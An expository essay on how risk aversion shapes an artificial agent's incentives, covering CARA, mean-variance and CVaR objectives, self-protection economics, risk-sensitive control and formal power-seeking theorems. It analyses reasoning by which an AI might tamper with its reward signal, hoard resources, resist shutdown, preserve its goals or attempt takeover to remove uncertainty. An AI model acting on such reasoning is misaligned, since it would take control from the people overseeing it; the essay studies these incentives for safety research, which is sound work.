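# Risk-Averse Agents and the Incentive to Remove Uncertainty by Control, Tampering and Resource Acquisition

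## Risk-averse agents and the value of certainty

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, observe that most people take a sure 50 over a 5% chance of 1,000. Engineers can build the same preference into artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue an objective, and they often do so for safety. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable machine learning, describes how an objective that penalises high variance or catastrophic failures can favour more conservative behaviour. Such an agent should avoid gambles that are unlikely to pay off and shortcuts that might go badly wrong.

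An agent that values an uncertain outcome less than a sure one also has a reason to seek control, because it gains by removing whatever makes outcomes uncertain. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of an agent whose designers want some quantity v to stay at 15, so they give it the utility function −(v − 15)². The agent has no reason to push v to a million. But the average of its utility is −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)², where E is the average and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the average. Once the average of v is 15, the agent can gain only by reducing the variance, which gives it a reason to control whatever disturbs v. The post also mentions an older, more lurid version, in which an AI takes over the world and builds cameras to be sure that it made exactly 15 widgets.

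So risk aversion can hold an agent back or push it towards control. Which effect is stronger depends on what the agent dislikes, and on whether the available action would make a good outcome certain or only more likely.

### Objectives with and without risk aversion

In reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, an agent receives a reward r at each step, and the total over an episode is its return:

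G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find a policy (a rule for selecting actions) with the highest average return, E[G]. An agent that maximises E[G] is risk-neutral over return, meaning that it ranks gambles only by their average and is indifferent between a sure return of 90 and a one-in-ten chance of 900.

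An expected-utility agent maximises E[u(G)] instead, where u is a function that converts return into utility. If u is concave, so that its curve flattens as return grows, each extra unit adds less than the one before. Losing 10 then costs more utility than gaining 10 adds, and the agent prefers the average for sure to the gamble itself. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble X, the sure amount it values exactly as much, is

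CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

The gap between the average and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of an article from 1964, also calls an insurance premium. (Language models show such premiums too: *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5's at about 5% for the smallest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million.)

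The utility function that matters most in what follows has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is wealth, or whatever quantity the agent cares about, and a larger α means more risk aversion. The usual measure of a utility function's curvature is −u″(w)/u′(w), which for this function equals α at every level of wealth. A CARA agent therefore accepts the same bets with $1 in the bank as with $1 million. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have roughly this utility function over resources. It adds that CARA is the only kind of risk aversion for which choices don't depend on independent background risk, meaning uncertainty that is present whichever option the agent picks.

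CARA utility also has a ceiling. With α = 0.01 and w in dollars, $1,000 brings the agent within a hundredth of a percent of maximum utility. This agent values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at about $38, and no prize, however large, would raise the value of the flip above about $69.

Two other objectives come up often. A mean-variance agent maximises

E[X] − λVar(X),

where λ sets the price of variance. This is a close relative of CARA, since for small α the CARA certainty equivalent is approximately E[X] − (α/2)Var(X), as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show.

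Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within the worst fraction τ of cases. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a definition equivalent to

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/τ }.

At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as τ shrinks, it averages over only the worst outcomes. Higher values are better here, but some authors apply CVaR to losses, which reverses the sign. Over many steps, the best action for a CVaR agent can depend on the rewards it has already collected.

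### Disliking variance and disliking bad outcomes

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe sensitivity to risk in general as sensitivity to variance, and then ask why a risk-averse agent dislikes variance. One possible reason is that the agent does not know the probabilities. Another, which they concentrate on, is that variance brings bad outcomes with it. An agent that dislikes variance for this second reason does not object to variance among good outcomes.

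Two gambles show how mean-variance, CVaR and CARA agents differ. A hazard gamble pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A windfall gamble pays 80 with probability 0.9 and 180 otherwise. Both have a mean of 90 and a variance of 900, so a mean-variance agent values them equally, whatever its λ. A CVaR agent with τ = 0.1 values the hazard gamble at 0 and the windfall gamble at 80. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 also prefers the windfall gamble, but only mildly, valuing it at 86.5 and the hazard gamble at 84.1.

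The mean-variance objective can go beyond indifference and favor the worse option. With λ = 0.02, it values the windfall gamble at 90 − 18 = 72, so the agent prefers a flat 80, even though the gamble never pays less than 80. The agent rejects the gamble because the chance of a larger payoff adds variance. By contrast, *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) points out that CVaR concerns only a fraction of the possible outcomes, and a CVaR agent will ignore any variation outside its worst cases, however large.

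An agent that dislikes variance itself has a motive to control anything that could surprise it, even pleasantly, while an agent that dislikes bad outcomes has a motive to control only what could cause them and may leave the rest of the world alone.

### Resources, reward and the final goal

Risk aversion is always aversion to risk in some quantity, and sources that appear to disagree about it are sometimes measuring different quantities. Clatterbuck and colleagues measure outcomes in utility. In their example, Kate values dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. She has an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, but she books the mediocre one anyway. An agent that maximises expected utility would not do that, so it is risk-neutral by definition in their usage. Forethought measure outcomes in resources such as money and computing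 power, and an agent that maximises expected utility can be extremely risk-averse about those.

For an artificial agent at least three quantities are in play: the resources it holds, the reward it receives, and its final goal, meaning whatever it wants for its own sake. A payment scheme that Forethought work out shows how these come apart. Developers pay the agent during training, and they size the payments so that utility over wealth rises in a straight line with return:

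u(w) = βG + u(w₀)

Here w₀ is the agent's starting wealth and β is a positive constant. Any policy that raises the average return then also raises expected utility over wealth, so the two objectives rank all policies identically.

Suppose the agent starts with nothing and receives one payment, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.005. A return of 50 then earns it $28.77, and a return of 100 earns it $69.31. The agent is risk-neutral over reward, so it is indifferent between a sure return of 50 and a coin flip between 100 and 0, which also averages 50. In dollars, this means it is indifferent between a sure $28.77 and a coin flip that averages $34.66, so it is risk-averse over resources.

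Neither fact shows whether the agent is risk-averse about its final goal. Suppose it ultimately wants paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal in this field. If each dollar buys one paperclip, the agent is risk-averse over paperclips too. But perhaps paperclips get harder to make as the easy materials run out, so that $28.77 yields 50 of them and $69.31 yields 100. Then the agent is risk-neutral over paperclips, and it is cautious about money only because each extra dollar yields fewer of them.

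The mismatch can also be dangerous. Forethought consider an AI that is risk-averse over "points", a score that its developers control. If the AI also cares about paperclips in a way that leaves it nearly risk-neutral over resources, its caution about points may not stop it from gambling for everything else.

### Paying for complete certainty

In the hazard gamble above, an agent receives a return of 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the agent can make the 100 certain by giving up part of it, the most it will give up is 100 minus the value it puts on the gamble.

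A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at its average, 90, so it would give up at most 10 to get a certain 100 instead. For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, the average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 = 0.431, so its certainty equivalent is −100 × ln 0.431, or about 84.1, and it would give up at most about 15.9. The mean-variance approximation, with λ = 0.005, gives a certainty equivalent of 90 − 4.5 = 85.5 and a limit of 14.5.

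With τ = 0.2, a CVaR agent averages over the worst fifth of cases. Half of these are zeros and half are hundreds, so the average is 50 and the agent would pay up to 50 to remove the risk. With τ = 0.1, the worst tenth is all zeros, so the gamble is worth nothing to the agent and it would pay up to the full 100.

| Agent | Value of the gamble | Most it pays for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 90 | 10 |
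| Mean-variance, λ = 0.005 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 84.1 | 15.9 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 50 | 50 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) uses a common shorthand for CVaR, the average of all outcomes at or below the cut-off for the worst fraction τ. This works for continuous outcomes but fails for a gamble with two possible outcomes, like the one in this example. For τ = 0.2 the cut-off is 100, so the shorthand averages every case rather than only the worst 20%, and gives 90.

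Even the risk-neutral agent would pay up to 10 to remove the hazard, because doing so raises its average payoff by that amount. Risk aversion adds a premium to this existing incentive. For the CARA agent the premium is a modest 6 or so, but it grows with α, and at α = 0.1 the agent would pay about 77 in total. The most a CVaR agent would pay is 10/τ until τ falls to 0.1, where it reaches the whole prize. Knowing only that an agent is risk-averse therefore reveals very little about how strong its motive is. These figures assume that the payment removes the hazard completely, and an agent that can only make the hazard less likely may behave quite differently.

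### Where certainty could come from

In the example, the agent can buy certainty. A real agent would have to produce it, which it could do in three main ways. If it cares about reward, it can interfere with the process that produces or delivers the reward signal, so that the signal is high whatever happens in the world. It can accumulate resources, so that a shortage or breakdown no longer ruins the result. Resources help with almost any final goal, so this option would appeal to very different agents. Or it can gain control of other agents, particularly the people who might switch it off, change it or act unpredictably. Forethought has calculated how strong this last motive would be for an AI that might attempt a takeover.

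Tampering, resource acquisition and control can all fail. Developers may notice the interference with the reward signal and retrain the agent. Rivals may seize a stockpile, or its size may attract attention. If the agent tries to control people, they may shut it down, and it would lose everything it could have earned by cooperating. The agent is then exchanging one gamble for another, and its willingness to accept a lower expected reward for certainty does not predict what it will do.

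Suppose the agent facing the hazard gamble can attempt a takeover that yields 100 with probability 0.95, but failure means a loss of 100 rather than a payoff of 0. The average is still 90, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between trying and not trying. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the attempt at about 72 and leaving things as they are at 84. It therefore declines the attempt, even though it would give up more than the risk-neutral agent for a guaranteed 100.

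## When risk aversion makes an agent pay more to remove a hazard

An agent can pay to reduce a hazard in two ways. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens, and self-protection makes the loss less likely. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives examples from computer security, where backups and disaster recovery are self-insurance, and firewalls and phishing training are self-protection. Some measures do both, such as good brakes, which make a crash less likely and less severe.

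The economists Ehrlich and Becker drew this distinction in 1972. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984; journal version 1985), Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed that a more risk-averse agent spends more on self-insurance but may spend less on self-protection. Economists treated the result as a paradox and spent the next two decades working out when it applies.

### Why the payment can make things worse

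According to Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) in *Risk and Choice*, the main reason is that the agent pays for self-protection whether or not the loss happens. If the loss does happen, the agent is worse off than if it had suffered the same loss without paying.

Suppose an agent with wealth w could lose L, and spending e on self-protection lowers the chance of the loss to p(e). Its expected utility is

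p(e)u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))u(w − e).

Write B for its wealth in the bad outcome, w − e − L, and N for its wealth when nothing goes wrong, w − e. At the best level of spending,

−p′(e)[u(N) − u(B)] = p·u′(B) + (1 − p)·u′(N).

The left side is the benefit of making the loss slightly less likely, and the right side is the cost of having slightly less money in both outcomes. In *The economics of self-protection*, Peter (2024) compares two agents by rescaling the more risk-averse agent's utility to match the other's at N and B. The benefit is then the same for both, but the more risk-averse agent minds the payment more in the bad outcome and less in the good one, so the comparison depends on p. Risk aversion increases spending when the loss is unlikely, because the good outcome will probably occur, and reduces spending when the loss is likely enough. The threshold is exactly one half for quadratic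 utility, and for other utility functions it depends on the agents being compared.

Self-insurance has no such dividing line. If spending y reduces the loss to L(y), then at the best level of spending

p(−L′(y) − 1)u′(B) = (1 − p)u′(N).

With self-insurance, the agent gives up money in the good outcome to have more in the bad one. Risk aversion always favours more of this spending, because it raises the value of money in the bad outcome relative to the good one. Courbage, Rey and Treich note in *Prevention and precaution* that self-insurance works much like an ordinary insurance policy.

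Peter gives an example of self-protection in which an agent has 200 and a 65% chance of losing 100. It can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. Its wealth has an average of 135 and a variance of 2,275 whether or not it pays, but paying lowers its worst outcome from 100 to 70. Any agent whose utility function has a positive third derivative, which economists call prudence, will refuse to pay. CARA utility has this property, and a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay at most 27.9 for the reduction, while a risk-neutral agent would pay up to 30.

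### Halving a hazard and removing it

The hazard gamble of the previous section pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A CARA agent wants the average of e^(−αX) to be as low as possible. If the chance of getting nothing is p, that average is

A(p) = p + (1 − p)e^(−100α).

A payment of d lowers both outcomes by d, which multiplies the average by e^(αd). The most the agent will pay to cut the chance from p₀ to p₁ is therefore the d that solves e^(αd)A(p₁) = A(p₀), or

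d = (1/α) ln[A(p₀)/A(p₁)].

Halving the hazard means setting p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.05. Removing it means setting p₁ = 0, and since A(0) = e^(−100α), the formula becomes

d = 100 + (1/α) ln(0.1 + 0.9e^(−100α)).

The table also includes a measure that halves the loss, so the bad outcome yields 50, and one that cuts the chance of loss by 99%, to 0.1%.

| Agent | Halve the chance | Halve the loss | Remove 99% of the chance | Remove the hazard |
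|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| CARA, α = 0.05 | 12.6 | 40.1 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | 6.9 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 77.0 |
| CARA, α = 1 | 0.7 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 97.7 |

The amount the agent will pay to halve the loss, or to remove the hazard, rises steadily with risk aversion. The amount it will pay to halve the chance of the loss rises to a peak of about 13.8, near α = 0.037, and then falls. Above about α = 0.14, the agent will pay less for this than a risk-neutral agent would.

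The payment falls because a very risk-averse agent judges the gamble almost entirely by its worst outcome. Halving the chance of that outcome can at best halve A, and paying d multiplies A by e^(αd), so the agent will never pay more than (ln 2)/α. The same reasoning limits the payment for a 99% reduction to (ln 100)/α, which is 4.6 at α = 1. That agent would pay another 93 to eliminate the remaining 0.1% chance, while the agent with α = 0.01 would pay only about 0.2. An extremely risk-averse agent therefore sees little value in any fix that leaves some risk, even one that a mildly risk-averse agent would treat much like a certain fix.

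All this assumes that the agent pays even when the loss happens. Peter describes a variant in which it pays only on success, like a client whose lawyer works for a contingency fee. The agent with α = 1 would then pay about 97 to halve the chance of loss, up from 0.7, because the worst outcome is still 0. Predicting whether a very risk-averse agent will take a step that only improves its odds therefore requires knowing what the agent gives up if the step fails.

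Other kinds of risk aversion give different results. Halving the chance cuts the variance from 900 to 475, so a mean-variance agent would pay 5 + 425λ for it, which keeps growing with λ. This agent never shows the reversal, because a payment that is the same in both outcomes does not affect variance. A CVaR agent with τ = 0.1 would pay 50 to halve the chance, but one with τ = 0.05 would pay nothing, since its worst 5% of cases would still all be zeros. Both would pay 100 to remove the hazard. Chong studies how a CVaR agent should combine the two kinds of measure and finds that a mix can be best. Under value at risk, which depends only on the cut-off for the worst cases and not on how bad they are beyond it, the best plan never needs both.

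### Wheat growers and fungicide

*Self-protection and self-insurance in pest management* (Bougherara, Nauges and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to French wheat growers facing a fungal disease. Before planting, a grower can make the disease less likely by burying crop residues or choosing a safer crop rotation. In spring, once the rainfall is known, the grower can spray a fungicide that prevents the disease completely in the model. If growers have CARA utility and rain makes the early measures less effective, more risk-averse growers spend less on those measures and spray more often.

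This can happen with their benchmark figures, in which the disease costs €100 per hectare and spraying costs €40. After the early measures, the chance of disease in a dry spring is 10%, the same hazard as in the table. A grower with α = 0.01 per euro would pay up to €15.90 to remove it, so does not spray. A grower with α = 0.05 would pay up to €55.10, so sprays. That grower would also spray in a wet spring, when the danger is greater, so the early measures are a waste of money.

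An α of 0.05 per euro is extreme for a farmer, though. In the paper's simulations, which draw on a survey of 59 growers, risk aversion has a fairly small effect. Costs and beliefs about the disease matter more.

### Controllers that correct harder

So far the agent has faced one hazard and made one payment. Many systems instead face a stream of small disturbances and must keep correcting for them, as an autopilot does in gusty wind. Engineers have studied risk-averse versions of this problem since the 1970s, and *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2020) cites Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) among the early work.

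In one dimension, let x be the deviation from a target and u the correction. The next deviation is

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ,

where w is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Each step costs qx² + ru², so both deviations and corrections are expensive. An ordinary controller minimises the average total cost, E[C]. A risk-averse one minimises

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θC)],

which is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent that dislikes cost, with θ in the place of α. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) notes that this criterion reflects every moment of the cost, not only its mean and variance.

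The solution works backwards from the last step. Suppose a deviation x at the next step will lead to a future cost of Px², plus a constant. If the current correction aims for a deviation of m = ax + bu, the noise turns this into m + w. Averaging the exponential over the noise gives a cost of P̃m² plus a constant, where

P̃ = P/(1 − 2θσ²P).

The controller then chooses u to minimise ru² + P̃(ax + bu)², which gives

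u = −abP̃x/(r + b²P̃)

and a new value of P for the current step,

P_now = q + a²rP̃/(r + b²P̃).

This is the Riccati equation, the standard tool for such problems, with P̃ in place of P. It is the one-dimensional case of an equation in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026). Since P̃ is larger than P, the risk-averse controller corrects harder, as if future deviations were penalized more heavily. Its correction also grows with the noise variance σ², which has no effect on the ordinary controller's correction.

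The same paper notes that the equation also solves a worst-case problem, in which an opponent chooses disturbances to raise the cost but is penalized for large ones. The risk-averse controller therefore acts as if the noise will push the system further in the direction it has already strayed.

The formula for P̃ is valid only when 2θσ²P is below 1. The probability density of a disturbance w falls as e^(−w²/(2σ²)), while the exponential of its cost grows as e^(θPw²). When 2θσ²P reaches 1, the growth offsets the decay and the average exponential cost is infinite. If this happens under every policy, the objective can't rank them. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls this "neurotic breakdown". It can happen only if costs can grow without limit, and *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) points out that the objective stays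 well defined at any θ if the dynamics are bounded.

Take a = b = q = r = σ² = 1 and let the system run for a long time. P then settles at the positive solution of

P² − P − 1/(1 − 2θ) = 0,

and the controller cancels a fraction P − 1 of each deviation. A risk-neutral controller cancels 62%. This rises to 72% at θ = 0.1 and 88% at θ = 0.2. At θ = 0.25 it would reach 100%, but there P = 2 and 2θσ²P = 1, so the long-run cost per step is infinite under every policy.

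Correcting harder has limited benefits. Raising θ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the long-run variance of the deviation from 1.17 to 1.01 but raises the average cost of the corrections by 77%. The variance cannot fall below 1, because each new disturbance arrives after the correction.

The controller would therefore gain more by stopping the disturbances at their source. Without noise, a system that starts on target incurs no cost. The most a controller would pay per step to eliminate the noise is −(1/(2θ)) ln(1 − 2θσ²P). This is 1.6 for a risk-neutral controller, 2.1 at θ = 0.1 and 3.5 at θ = 0.2, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 0.25. Partial measures are also attractive here, because reducing the noise variance makes every disturbance smaller and so works like self-insurance. At θ = 0.2, the controller would pay up to 2.4 to halve the variance, compared with 3.5 to eliminate it.

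### Cheaper ways to reduce uncertainty

An agent may not need to control the source of a hazard, because other ways of dealing with it, such as diversifying, can cost less. Suppose the agent can replace the single gamble for 100, at no cost, with ten independent gambles for 10 each, all with the same 90% chance of paying. For α = 0.1, this raises the value of the bet to the agent from 23.0 to 84.1 and lowers the most it would pay for complete certainty from 77.0 to 15.9.

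The agent can also hedge by buying a contract that pays out when the loss happens. A contract that pays 100 in the bad outcome has a fair price of 10 and leaves the agent with a certain 90. However risk-averse the agent is, it would then pay at most 10 to remove the hazard, because the hedge removes the same risk for that price. Courbage and colleagues credit Ehrlich and Becker with the finding that insurance replaces self-insurance but can encourage self-protection. If the price of full cover falls in line with the hazard, halving the hazard saves every agent 5. That is less than the 12.6 that halving was worth to the uninsured agent with α = 0.05, but much more than the 0.7 it was worth at α = 1.

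Information helps when the agent can still act on it. Suppose removing the hazard costs 15. An agent that pays in advance gets 85 for certain. An agent that can first find out whether the loss is coming pays only one time in ten, and at α = 0.01 its position is worth 98.4. Peter cites Immordino's (2000) result that, under CARA utility, better information about the severity of a loss reduces spending on self-protection.

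Courbage and colleagues describe 1991 work by Briys and others showing that when a measure may not work, even self-insurance need not rise with risk aversion, because the agent might pay for the measure and still suffer the full loss. In the hazard gamble, the agent with α = 1 would rather do nothing than pay 5 for a measure that works 99% of the time, although the measure would be well worth that price to a risk-neutral agent.

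Control is most attractive when a hazard threatens everything the agent has, so that diversifying does not help, and when nobody will insure against it and no warning would come early enough to be useful. Shutdown could look like this to an AI system with many projects, since it would end all of them at once.

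## What theorems about power-seeking say once chance is involved

Shutdown would interfere with almost any goal, and so would a shortage of money or computing power. People have therefore argued informally that agents with very different goals would all resist shutdown and gather resources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Several authors have studied how much of this can be proved about an agent whose goal is unknown. Most of their results concern agents that maximise expected utility. Because utility here measures success at the final goal, these agents are risk-neutral over that success.

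### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the return that an optimal agent could collect from it, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the highest average return available from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns a total into an average per step. If the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay permanently or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two states' rewards.

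The argument that agents tend to seek power works by counting reward functions. Suppose an agent can go left, into shutdown, or right, where it can pick either of two other final states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of either other state makes going right best. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the states, and the agent goes right in four.

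The paper also uses "most" reward functions in this sense. Within any family of reward functions that differ only in which state gets which reward, at least as many favour the larger set of options as the smaller. Every member counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

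The main theorem applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. If relabelling the states can turn one group of long-run outcomes into part of a larger group, then the larger group is the better choice under most reward functions. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it when several other long-run outcomes are available.

Optimal agents do not always head for the state with the most power. In one example, a move leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach any of three places. Another move leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. If rewards are random, the first move is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour to the two places that the second move can also reach.

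Chance limits where the theorem applies, because the copy must also have matching probabilities. Suppose going left leads to certain shutdown, while going right leads to one state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Relabelling the states cannot turn a certain outcome into a 90/10 gamble, so the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in the environment can make the theorem's condition hard to satisfy.

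### Agents that are not optimal

The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions with an adjustable input, such as a reward function, is retargetable if rearranging that input can turn any decision for the smaller set of options into a decision for the larger one. If n different rearrangements always do this, and never produce the same input twice, then at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

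Many decision rules meet the condition, including picking an outcome at random and learning by trial and error which action gives the most reward, but a rule that always picks the same option does not. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, a weak learning algorithm that never leaves the first room cannot be retargeted to do so, while one that explores well can. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

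A worst-case agent, the limit of a CVaR agent as τ approaches 0, judges each option by the worst outcome it could lead to. It passes the same test, because if two outcomes swap utilities, the agent's evaluations of them swap too, and the counting works as before. The symmetry argument therefore applies to both risk-averse and risk-neutral agents. But it only covers comparisons between options whose probabilities match, so it doesn't establish whether an agent with an unknown goal would prefer a certain outcome to a gamble.

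### Choices that leave less up to chance

Gallow takes up that question in *Instrumental Divergence*. A superintelligent agent has a desire function that gives every possible world a number, and nobody knows these numbers. Gallow assumes they are independent, have the same mean, and are each equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

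If there are only two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, however different their consequences. So no act in a longer list can have more than a 50% chance of being chosen, since the agent would have to prefer it to every alternative. Gallow also proves that if the agent has n acts to choose from and no two of them can lead to the same world, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen.

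Between these limits, acts that leave less up to chance do better. This result needs the stronger assumption that the numbers come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. If act A leads to world W with probability P(W), the standard deviation of its expected utility is

σ√(ΣP(W)²).

This standard deviation is σ for an act with a certain result, 0.71σ for a coin flip between two worlds, and 0.32σ for an even gamble among ten. Gambles average good worlds with bad ones, so their expected utilities cluster in the middle. Those of sure things are more spread out, so they are more often the highest and also more often the lowest.

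The effect is small. An agent choosing between one sure thing and two separate coin flips takes the sure thing about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time. Risk aversion doesn't cause the effect, because Gallow's agent is risk-neutral over how well its desires are satisfied.

It is also unclear which real choices leave less up to chance. Removing humanity might make the future more predictable, but the result of the attempt would depend on how people responded, so trying could be the less predictable option. An agent that improved its own intelligence might be less sure of what it would later choose. Gallow concludes that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its survival, cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition.

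### Keeping options open

Gallow does find a stronger bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If its desires are random, it takes the first prize only one time in ten. The 50% limit still holds because it applies to complete plans, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

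An agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to stay alive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because so many plans begin with playing.

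A worst-case agent would instead take the safe option for more than half of all random goals. Every plan that begins with playing carries some chance of death in the first round, so the agent will not play if it prefers the safe option to that death, as it does for half of all random goals. It also takes the safe option for some of the other goals.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping current desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that settles the choice in advance. The agent gets the better of two outcomes if it keeps its desires and only one outcome if it changes them, so if the three are equally likely to be best, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent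 to preserve its goals.

### Three outcomes

A small example distinguishes the appeal of certainty from the appeal of control. Suppose the values an agent places on outcomes A, B and C are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can choose either A for certain or a coin flip between B and C.

A risk-neutral agent takes the sure outcome A if it is worth more than the average of B and C, which happens half the time. A worst-case agent takes A unless it is the worst of the three, so it takes A two thirds of the time. A CARA agent falls in between, taking A 52% of the time when α = 1 and 61% when α = 10, where α is its risk aversion over the value of the outcomes. Risk aversion over the final goal therefore makes an agent more likely to take the sure outcome.

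If a free choice between B and C replaces the coin flip, every agent takes A only if A is the best of the three, and so chooses control two thirds of the time. Risk aversion makes no difference because neither option involves chance.

Control may also be unreliable, so that an agent that picks B or C sometimes gets the other one. If its choice takes effect with probability q, a risk-neutral agent gives up A with probability (1 + q)/3. For a worst-case agent, the probability stays at one third until q reaches 1, when it jumps to two thirds.

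| Alternative to a certain A | Risk-neutral | CARA, α = 10 | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between B and C | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| Choice that works 90% of the time | 63% | 50% | 33% |
| Choice that works 99% of the time | 66% | 60% | 33% |
| Choice that always works | 67% | 67% | 67% |

*How often each agent gives up A for the alternative*

When control is already almost fully reliable, making it more reliable matters little to the risk-neutral agent, but only the last 1% of reliability matters to the worst-case agent. The last 1% of the hazard in the previous section mattered to an extremely risk-averse agent in the same way.

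### Ranking options by power

Real choices are rarely between one reachable outcome and two. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks whether situations can be ranked by power in general without knowing the agent's goal. In each situation, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. Tarsney assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that its utility function is as likely to favour one outcome as another, with no possibility ruled out.

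If one set of lotteries strictly contains another, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger, because it can improve on any lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney proves weaker versions of these results for sets that match only after relabeling the outcomes.

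The near-certainty does not carry over to a worst-case agent. A lottery whose probabilities can be shifted in any direction gives every outcome some chance, including the worst. This agent gains nothing from a lower probability of the worst outcome unless that probability falls to zero.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking is possible. The counterexample compares two situations with the same three possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a coin flip between the other two. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes does better in the first situation, where it can rule out the third, while an agent that likes only one does better in the second, where it can get that outcome with a chance of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Neither situation therefore offers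 more power to both agents.

An agent that is risk-averse over its final goal leans towards the power to prevent an outcome over the power to bring one about. Set the value of the worst outcome at 0, the best at 1 and the middle one at m. To a risk-neutral agent, ruling out the worst outcome is worth (1 + m)/2 and promoting the best is worth (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers to rule out the worst if m is above 1/3. This happens two thirds of the time if the outcomes' values are independent and uniform. A concave utility function raises m, which makes this preference more common, and an agent that judges options by their worst case always has it.

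Rankings matter less when absolute power is available, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would rank anything above that. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, because small changes in probability change expected utility only slightly. The table above shows why this argument fails for a worst-case agent, which values a 99% chance of success no more than a 50% chance.

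### Costs, failure and trained goals

Power gained without effort or risk would be useful to almost any agent, but agents usually have to pursue it. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of his aims but would take too much time and might not work. Tarsney considers an agent that must risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. If that position extends its options in every direction, an expected-utility maximiser will accept a small enough risk. An agent that judges each choice by its worst possible outcome will not accept any risk if the bad outcome is worse than anything it would otherwise face.

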